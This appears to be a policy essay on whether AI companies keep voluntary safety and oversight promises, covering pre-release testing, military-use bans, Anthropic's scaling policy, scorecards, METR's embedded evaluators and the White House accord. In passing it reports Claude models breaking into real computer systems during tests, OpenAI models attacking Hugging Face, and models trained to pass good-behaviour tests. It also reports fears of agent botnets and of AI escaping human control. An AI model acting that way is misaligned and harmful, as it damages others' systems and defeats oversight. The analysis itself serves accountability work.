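At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. By the following April, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Google has since admitted that the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

Access then improved. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore kept the promise of pre-release access late, at least for those models.

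Google's case is harder to classify. If the Bletchley agreement covered every major model, Google broke it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the companies never published terms specifying which models they would share or how many days before release, so Google could argue that sharing others was enough. Baroness Kidron, one of the parliamentarians who signed the letter, asked for the identity of the testers, which would have settled the matter. If the date of each test were also published, anyone could tell whether an institute had seen a model in time to object.

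### Bans on military use

Several companies once banned military work. These bans had no end date, so a company could keep its ban for years and still withdraw it. The bans did not concern oversight, but they show how long a company can keep a promise that conflicts with what a large customer wants.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. It also announced that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. The Future of Life Institute records several later steps away from the pledge, including a $1.2 billion cloud contract, shared with Amazon, for Israel's government and military in 2021. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. The post explaining the decision, co-written by Hassabis, cited a "complex geopolitical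 landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Google had bought his company, DeepMind, in 2014 on terms that kept its technology out of military use. By May 2026 the Pentagon had a deal to use Gemini on classified networks.

OpenAI quietly deleted "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, though it kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons. By December it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. It justified the work by saying that potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems. In November 2024 Meta exempted American government agencies and defence contractors from its ban on military use. Anthropic also took on defence work, but it kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons even when it lost a contract as a result.

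All of these bans belong under "withdrawn", though it is debatable whether Google's work for Israel had already broken its ban. The companies may have been right to change their minds. Wildeford allows for this and counts flexibility as an advantage of voluntary commitments. Google published its reasons, but anyone relying on OpenAI's rule would have had to notice that three words were missing. A legislator in 2018 who treated Google's list as a substitute for a law on military AI would have had less than seven years of protection.

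### Anthropic's commitments after 2025

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that Anthropic had a good history of sticking to its commitments, and contrasted this with some rivals. "So far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well," he added (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

That was reasonable to say at the time, but Anthropic's policy had not yet required much of the company. Anthropic still placed its models at the second of its safety levels, where it judged the risks comparable to those of other technologies. Amodei said the models might reach the third level that year, which would require stricter safeguards to prevent them from being stolen or helping people make weapons.

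Anthropic kept a promise that took real work to keep when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level safeguards, although it wasn't certain that the model needed them. The company met the security standard for that level, but about a week before the release it had made the standard easier to meet by narrowing it so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to its systems.

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted until February 2026. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect that January, the company published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the main policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. Anthropic did keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators. It admitted them in October 2026, about a month after Amodei made the promise. His 2025 claim would now need a large exception for the pause, which was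 the company's most demanding commitment.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its first policy, meeting that threshold could have meant a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

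Anthropic's current policy contains no automatic pause. The April 2026 version, which the Future of Life Institute reviewed, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months explaining how it decided, given the risks, whether to continue development and deployment. Anthropic may also have to delay a model, but only in certain competitive situations that it identifies itself.

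Anthropic told the public that it had met the threshold, which counts as a promise kept. But the consequences for the company were much milder than they would have been under the 2023 policy, so we can't tell what Anthropic would have said if declaring this had meant stopping. Outsiders can't yet judge whether Anthropic has met any duty to delay, but they can check whether it meets its duty to report. If that duty still stands, Anthropic must publish at least one new risk report by 10 May 2027.

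### How much a kept promise should change one's mind

The value of each of these cases as evidence depends on how hard the promise was to keep. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. Call a company committed if it would keep its promises on oversight even when that became expensive, and suppose an observer starts out 50% sure that a particular company is committed. Let *c* be the share of committed companies that keep a promise of a given kind, and *u* the share of uncommitted companies that keep it. If the company keeps the promise, the observer's new estimate should be

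0.5*c* / (0.5*c* + 0.5*u*)

If the company breaks the promise, 1 − *c* and 1 − *u* replace *c* and *u*. The table uses invented shares to show the results for an easy promise, such as publishing a document, and a hard one, such as delaying a profitable model.

| Promise | Committed companies that keep it | Uncommitted companies that keep it | Estimate if kept | Estimate if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
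| Easy | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Hard | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Keeping an easy promise barely raises the probability that a company is committed, because most uncommitted companies would have kept it too. A company would have to keep about eight easy promises to gain as much trust as it gains from keeping one hard one. It would need to keep even more if the promises aren't separate tests, and they may not be, since the same small policy team may write all the documents.

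Breaking the easy promise damages a company's credibility as much as breaking the hard one. Few companies fail to publish a document, but in this example uncommitted companies are four times as likely to fail as committed ones. Mistral's missing framework is therefore stronger evidence about its commitment than Anthropic's on-time framework is about Anthropic's.

The same method works for withdrawn promises. If uncommitted companies are twice as likely as committed ones to withdraw a certain promise, a withdrawal lowers the estimated probability that the company is committed from 50% to 33%. Someone who thinks both kinds of company were equally likely to withdraw it, perhaps because it had become pointless, should not change the estimate. Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's pause promise is about how much more likely an uncommitted company would be to withdraw it than a committed one.

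### What happened to corporate climate targets

Nobody has a long enough record of AI promises to estimate the share that are kept, but companies have made dated, numerical promises about carbon emissions for many years. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets fell due in 2020 (*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, *Nature Climate Change*).

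| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% |

More than three times as many companies stopped reporting on their targets as were known to have missed them. Some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But where Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from a company's disclosed emissions, 63% of the unreported targets would have been missed. If that rate held for all 320 unreported targets, about 28% of the companies missed their targets, rather than the 8.5% known to have done so. The pandemic explains little of the lapse in reporting, because companies stopped reporting on only 15% of these targets in 2020 itself.

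The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had admitted missing the target in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found that failure had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing the targets had improved both media sentiment and ratings.

Companies still make climate promises. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

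A reasonable starting estimate is that companies keep about 60% of their dated promises. Nine of 16 companies (56%) met the Seoul deadline, which is close to that rate, though with so few companies the match could be luck. Emissions targets are an imperfect guide to AI promises because companies reported their own results, and many could meet a target by buying cleaner electricity, which is very different from holding back a flagship product. The most useful lesson for AI is to look for promises that companies have stopped mentioning. Companies that received more press coverage on climate were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to quietly drop them, which suggests that public tracking of promises helps.

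### Promises kept before competition became fierce

One objection is that a record from calmer years predicts little about a more competitive market. A company that published its test results in 2024 may have done so because little depended on them. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, quoted by Gallagher, predicted that companies would easily discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that even a company founded for safety needs investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't pay for commitments that reduce their returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

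The objection is largely right about good track records. A promise that looked hard to keep was easy in practice if no rival was close enough to take advantage, and the observer should score it as easy. By that standard, most of what companies did before 2025 is weak evidence of their credibility. OpenAI's two-week halt to training in August 2026 and Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators that October deserve more weight, because both companies had strong rivals by then.

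A company that broke its promises when the pressure was low will probably do worse when it is high, because stronger competition gives it more reasons to break them. Google took five months to disclose when a government institute had received its model, though it had almost nothing to lose by disclosing this. That is a reason to doubt that Google would keep a promise to wait for such an institute's approval while a competitor is about to release a better model, unless a law requires it to wait.

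## Trackers and scorecards: how outsiders grade the companies

Following even one company's promises closely takes a lot of work, so most legislators, journalists and investors rely on someone else's summary. Several groups publish trackers or scorecards that record or grade what AI companies have promised and done. A grade is easy to quote, but it depends on the grader's choices, which people who quote it rarely examine.

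Graders first choose indicators, which are specific questions such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. They gather evidence on each one and turn it into a score. A company that gave testers two days with its model might get full marks on a yes-or-no question but three out of ten on a finer scale. The graders then decide how much each indicator should count and average the scores accordingly.

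When a grader scores companies on both outside testing and the documents they publish, the weight given to each can determine which company comes first.

| Company | Outside testing | Published documents | Average if both count equally | Average if testing counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 70 | 62 |

Company B ranks first under equal weights, but Company A overtakes it once testing counts for more than 62.5% of the score. Both rankings are reasonable, because someone interested in oversight has good reason to give testing more weight, while a customer who wants clear documentation might not.

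### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Eight companies joined the original seven signatories of the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford graded all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic was next with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 52%.

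| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
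| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. One of the 11, Palantir, scores zero in the study's text but gets full marks in its detailed table. Counting those marks would raise the average for this commitment to 23%.

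A company earned a point only if its own documents, published up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the companies' promise to "commit generally" to protecting children, where the team had to decide what would count.

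A zero means that the team found no relevant document, or none that was good enough. It doesn't mean that the company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven without leaving any public evidence.

A zero is stronger evidence that a company doesn't follow a practice when companies that do follow it usually publish proof. Suppose half of all companies follow a certain practice, and 60% of those publish proof. A zero then lowers the chance that a company follows the practice from 50% to 29%. But companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so perhaps only 20% of those with strong protections would describe them. In that case, a zero lowers the chance only to 44%. This makes the 17% for security, the study's most striking result, one of the hardest to interpret.

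Some of the points awarded are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic received full marks for watermarking audio and images because it made no models that produced them. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The team gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

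Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. But membership alone was enough to earn two of the 30 points, both for sharing information, which could account for up to 7 percentage points of the 33-percentage-point gap. Larger companies may also simply publish more.

In the study, the ranking of Google and Microsoft depends on how the scores are weighted. Google leads 77% to 73% if each of the 30 indicators counts equally, but Microsoft leads 74% to 72% if each of the eight commitments does. Microsoft did better on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which has only two indicators, while Google did better on public reporting, which has seven.

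For oversight, the individual indicators are more useful than the totals. Eight of the 16 companies got the point for using outside experts in red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues published every score with a reason for it, so anyone can look up these results or recalculate the ranking.

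### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies twice a year on a wider range of conduct. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F.

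| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
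| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety means preparing for AI that humans might be unable to control. The index's summary lists the highest grade in that domain as C-, but the table shows nothing above D+. The text also lists OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one place, but the table shows C.

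Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. A C+ is worth 2.3 points and the institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed that grade by 0.02 points. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and a headline about its fall could describe a tiny change in score.

Changing the domain weights would make little difference at the top, because Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The weights matter more lower down. xAI received an F for current harms after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. Judging by the published letter grades, leaving that domain out would move xAI from seventh place to about fifth. The images are serious, but they are weak evidence of whether xAI would let inspectors in.

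Most of the index is about other things than oversight. The table sorts its indicators by how closely they bear on outside scrutiny.

| Relation to oversight | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | Independent review of safety tests; outside testing before release; rewards for reporting flaws; reporting incidents to governments; lobbying on safety laws |
| Indirect | 9 | Who controls the company; who is responsible for risk; three on whistleblowing; support for outside researchers; participation in the Seoul, EU and G7 schemes |
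| Little or none | 23 | Benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, military use, technical research and others |

A reader can't turn the five direct indicators into an oversight grade, because the experts gave each company one grade per domain and could weigh that domain's indicators as they liked. Not every expert graded every domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades private.

The experts' comments are more useful than the grades. The experts found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The experts also wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Anthropic gave METR employee-like access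 after that, in October, so its assessment may well be different in the next edition.

### Four smaller trackers

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker assesses only whether companies published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, and whether those frameworks contained everything required. This is easier to judge than whether a company is safe. The tracker's count of ten companies that fell short is from the February 2025 deadline and predates revisions such as Anthropic's in 2026.

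SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the frameworks themselves on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In July 2025 Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, and SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak". SaferAI updated the ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, from the data and computing power behind a model to how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The 2025 edition rewrote many indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive.

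AI Lab Watch, run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed what companies were doing to prevent catastrophes. He last updated it in September 2025. It remains useful for judging earlier conduct, but its scores do not cover 2026.

Some of these trackers draw on others. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of research to grade existential safety. So if two of them rank Anthropic first, the second ranking confirms the first less than it seems to.

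### What reviewers with inside access found

METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators now work inside Anthropic, has seen material that the scorecards never include. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assessed the danger from AI agents used inside the companies. METR (2026) also reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later published a second version of the review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

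In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards. Anthropic had left examples out of the public version of the risk report that made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

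A scorecard based on the public report would therefore probably have graded Anthropic's monitoring too generously. Readers usually can't tell whether the information a company leaves out is unfavourable, but here reviewers saw what Anthropic had withheld, and it was. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it is a reason to give less credit for a safeguard that only the company has described.

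The November reviews concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading measures. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

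In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though outsiders can't tell how much the review contributed.

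Greater access did not give the public more evidence. For the October review, METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and list what it could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only if METR is more impartial.

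Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't impartial enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also acknowledges that the companies it assesses have given it access and tokens, in effect free use of their models. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

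Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published the two sets of reviews of Anthropic's August report. Both contained findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred not to see published, so the social ties did not prevent criticism. But his point about authority still stands, because METR agreed with the company's main conclusion each time and nobody has yet seen what would happen if it disagreed.

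Giving outside reviewers inside access can also uncover problems before they write a review. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling records for METR in August, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A scorecard published at the end of July could not have included that case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

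### Objections to scorecards

Critics say that scorecards reward disclosure more than conduct. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. A careless company with a good communications team may therefore outscore a careful one that publishes little. Wang and colleagues reply that companies made these promises in public and can usually prove more than they do without giving away secrets. For each of their three indicators on securing model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Oversight also requires disclosure, so a low score for secrecy is fair as long as nobody reads it as proof of unsafe models.

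Another complaint is that the graders' views and funders could bias the grades. One of the Future of Life Institute's indicators records whether a company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. Another gives credit for answering the institute's survey. A company could reasonably decline both and still welcome inspectors. But outside experts decide the grades and can ignore any indicator, and the institute publishes the evidence it gives them, so sceptics can grade the companies themselves. Donations don't seem to buy good grades either. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and xAI, which he later founded, received a failing grade.

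Companies may also learn what graders look for. Anthropic has a web page that matches its actions to each of its voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues praised the page as a model for others. Such a page makes checking easier, but it can raise a company's score even if the company doesn't change what it does. Stanford's team found that replacing the indicators makes it harder to raise a score this way, though it also makes results harder to compare from year to year.

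The problem is worse when graders use tests of the models themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that training may simply have taught a model to do well on the tests for good behaviour. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accounts follow a standard form, but AI companies don't yet make standard claims about safety. Cotra therefore wants AI companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that many people can debate it, instead of a few evaluators judging it in private. METR's November redactions show how much a company may resist this when the evidence is commercially valuable.

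Trackers also disagree. OpenAI narrowly beats Anthropic on the White House commitments, while Anthropic beats OpenAI in the institute's index. Some disagreement is harmless, because the first tracker covers eight promises up to the end of 2024 and the index covers general safety practices up to June 2026. Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct conflict too. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and traced 56% of their disagreement to measuring the same thing in different ways, 38% to covering different things, and only 6% to different weights. If AI scorecards are similar, a reader who finds two in conflict should check the evidence behind particular indicators before looking at the weights.

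### Using a score to judge a new promise

Nine of the companies that Wang and colleagues graded had also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The scores rest on evidence from before that deadline, so readers can compare them with what the companies later did.

| Score on the White House commitments | Published a framework by March 2025 | Had published none by December 2025 |
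|---|---|---|
| 67% or more | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| Below 67% | Cohere | IBM, Inflection |

The scores closely match the outcome, but nine companies are too few to prove much, and three of the successful ones had published frameworks before they made the promise. Still, a company that documents how it keeps one set of promises seems likely to publish the next document it promises.

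High scores were a poor predictor of whether companies would keep more demanding promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored at least 67%, but by June 2026 all four had weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google, which scored 77%, also published its reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The indicators mostly measure whether a company has published or set up something, which it can do without giving up a profitable release.

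Averaging can hide the failure that matters most. One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still received the highest grade, a B-, because the rest of the document was more detailed than its rivals'. For someone deciding whether to believe a new promise to stop, that retreat matters far more than the quality of the rest of the document.

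The institute's evidence is also too old to include OpenAI's pause in training in August or the evaluators Anthropic admitted in October, both of which are closer to what the companies now promise than most of the 37 indicators are. A legislator considering a company's offer to accept inspectors would learn most from its record with earlier testers: how soon they got the model, what they could publish, and whether the company ever delayed a release because of what they found. No current scorecard covers such delays.

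## The criteria applied to three statements from autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, as measured by how well a model predicts text. The table shows how each statement rates on the criteria as of 5 December 2026.

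| Question | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | White House accord | OpenAI's proposed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of statement is it? | Unconditional promise | Signed undertaking | Proposal that companies act together |
| What does it cost the speaker? | Some risk to secrets and reputation, reduced by a right to redact | Very little | Almost nothing so far |
| How specific is it? | Fairly clear about access, vague about how long it lasts | Clear about who checks whom, vague about standards and dates | Names a yardstick, but companies still have to agree on the limits |
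| Who can enforce it? | Mainly Anthropic itself | Mainly each company's board | Nobody yet |
| What does it depend on? | Nothing | Nothing | Rivals' agreement, a workable measure and antitrust law |
| What has happened since? | Six METR staff have started work | Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators | Anthropic has published its own figures and criticised the measure |
| What should one look for within a year? | Whether METR keeps its access after disagreeing with Anthropic | Whether all six companies name an auditor and publish its conclusions | Whether OpenAI accepts a numerical limit |

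### Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI might go wrong. He thought an extra year or two could be very useful now because researchers can learn much more from today's models.

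Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that would let outsiders check whether a company is taking that time. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He wanted governments to require the same of other companies, but he did not make Anthropic's promise depend on their doing so.

Anthropic announced 33 days later that a team from METR had begun to receive access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). That makes the promise more precise,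 because "employee-like" could describe the access of a salesperson or of an engineer who trains the models. It also means that METR may not see what other departments keep from the risk-assessment team.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an odd choice by that standard, because in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and to help business customers adopt it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

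The promise exposes the company to some real risk, because six outsiders can now see confidential work and may find something embarrassing. The risk is greater for a careless company than for a careful one, as a costly signal requires. But it is smaller if the company can remove damaging passages, so the rules on publication matter a great deal.

News reports emphasised different parts of those rules. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, focused on METR's ability to publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, while EconoTimes focused on Anthropic's ability to require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. These accounts are compatible, since METR could still publish its main conclusions in its heavily redacted November assessment and disclose whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

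Under terms like these, Anthropic may be able to stop METR from proving a bad conclusion, though not from announcing it. If the details of a test are secret, nobody else can repeat it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

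Enforcement is weaker still. Amodei promised "ongoing" access, which sets no minimum period. Gyges is right to question Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But he goes too far in suspecting that the plan is an attempt to evade oversight, because METR has since published several criticisms of Anthropic.

Even bank supervisors, who have legal powers, can miss a great deal. In 2012 an American bank regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A US Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left information about the trades out of its regular reports to the regulator. Authorities in the United States and Britain later fined the bank about $920 million. METR has six people at Anthropic and can't fine anyone.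 If Anthropic withheld something important and METR found out, METR's main recourse would be to tell the public.

Amodei hopes that competition for staff will push companies to behave well. In his November essay he wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to say so to the companies they had turned down. He said those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. If he is right, embedded evaluators could spread without a law, and Anthropic would lose recruits if it sent METR away. But the evidence is his own recollection, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give its rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

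### What the November essay added

Amodei's second essay outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better versions of itself without enough human control), and pacing frontier AI development more generally. He presents Anthropic's voluntary actions, including its work with embedded evaluators, as first steps towards following this framework.

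Anthropic's risk reports and its work with METR already partly meet the first three principles, and they require staff time and some loss of privacy. The two principles about speed would require a much greater sacrifice, because if Anthropic followed them alone, it could lose its lead over rivals. A voluntary step on either would therefore be better evidence of Anthropic's commitment than another published report. Outsiders can also check whether the company writes any of these steps into its Responsible Scaling Policy.

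Amodei calls the broader strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic builds leading models and its rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, which is a bad bargain if even the best company's practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that leading the field accelerates it, but replies that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a sacrifice, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

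He does strongly support two of Amodei's positions on legislation. Amodei wants a federal law to leave states mostly free to set stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions would disadvantage Anthropic if they became law, because all fifty states could still regulate the company and anyone it harmed through carelessness could still sue. Amodei also backs three bills that would tighten controls on chip technology, mainly to restrain China. He gives up less by supporting those, since Anthropic doesn't sell chips and the bills would hold back its foreign competitors.

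The most informative event in the next year would be a report in which METR publicly disagrees with Anthropic's main conclusion about the risk from a model. If METR kept its access afterwards, and Anthropic changed its plans or answered the criticism in detail, people should trust the promise much more. If Anthropic narrowed the access or let it lapse, they should trust it much less. If METR agrees with the company all year, it would help if METR reported whether it had received everything it asked for.

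### The White House accord

The accord's title is slightly misleading. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the text covers models that companies are building now (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the White House commitments of 2023, did not.

The fullest description of the text comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

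1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, and that stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

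If a model under test tries to reach the internet, an alarm should go off as the first layer. The internal team should already have tested the alarm, and the outside auditor should have checked that team's work. If the alarm fails, the board committee should hear about it and make sure somebody repairs it.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. After the fraud at Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies listed in the United States to have internal controls over their financial reports and an audit committee of independent directors. Outside auditors must follow standards set by a public oversight board, and a chief executive who willfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The AI accord has the same basic structure but states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary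 AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

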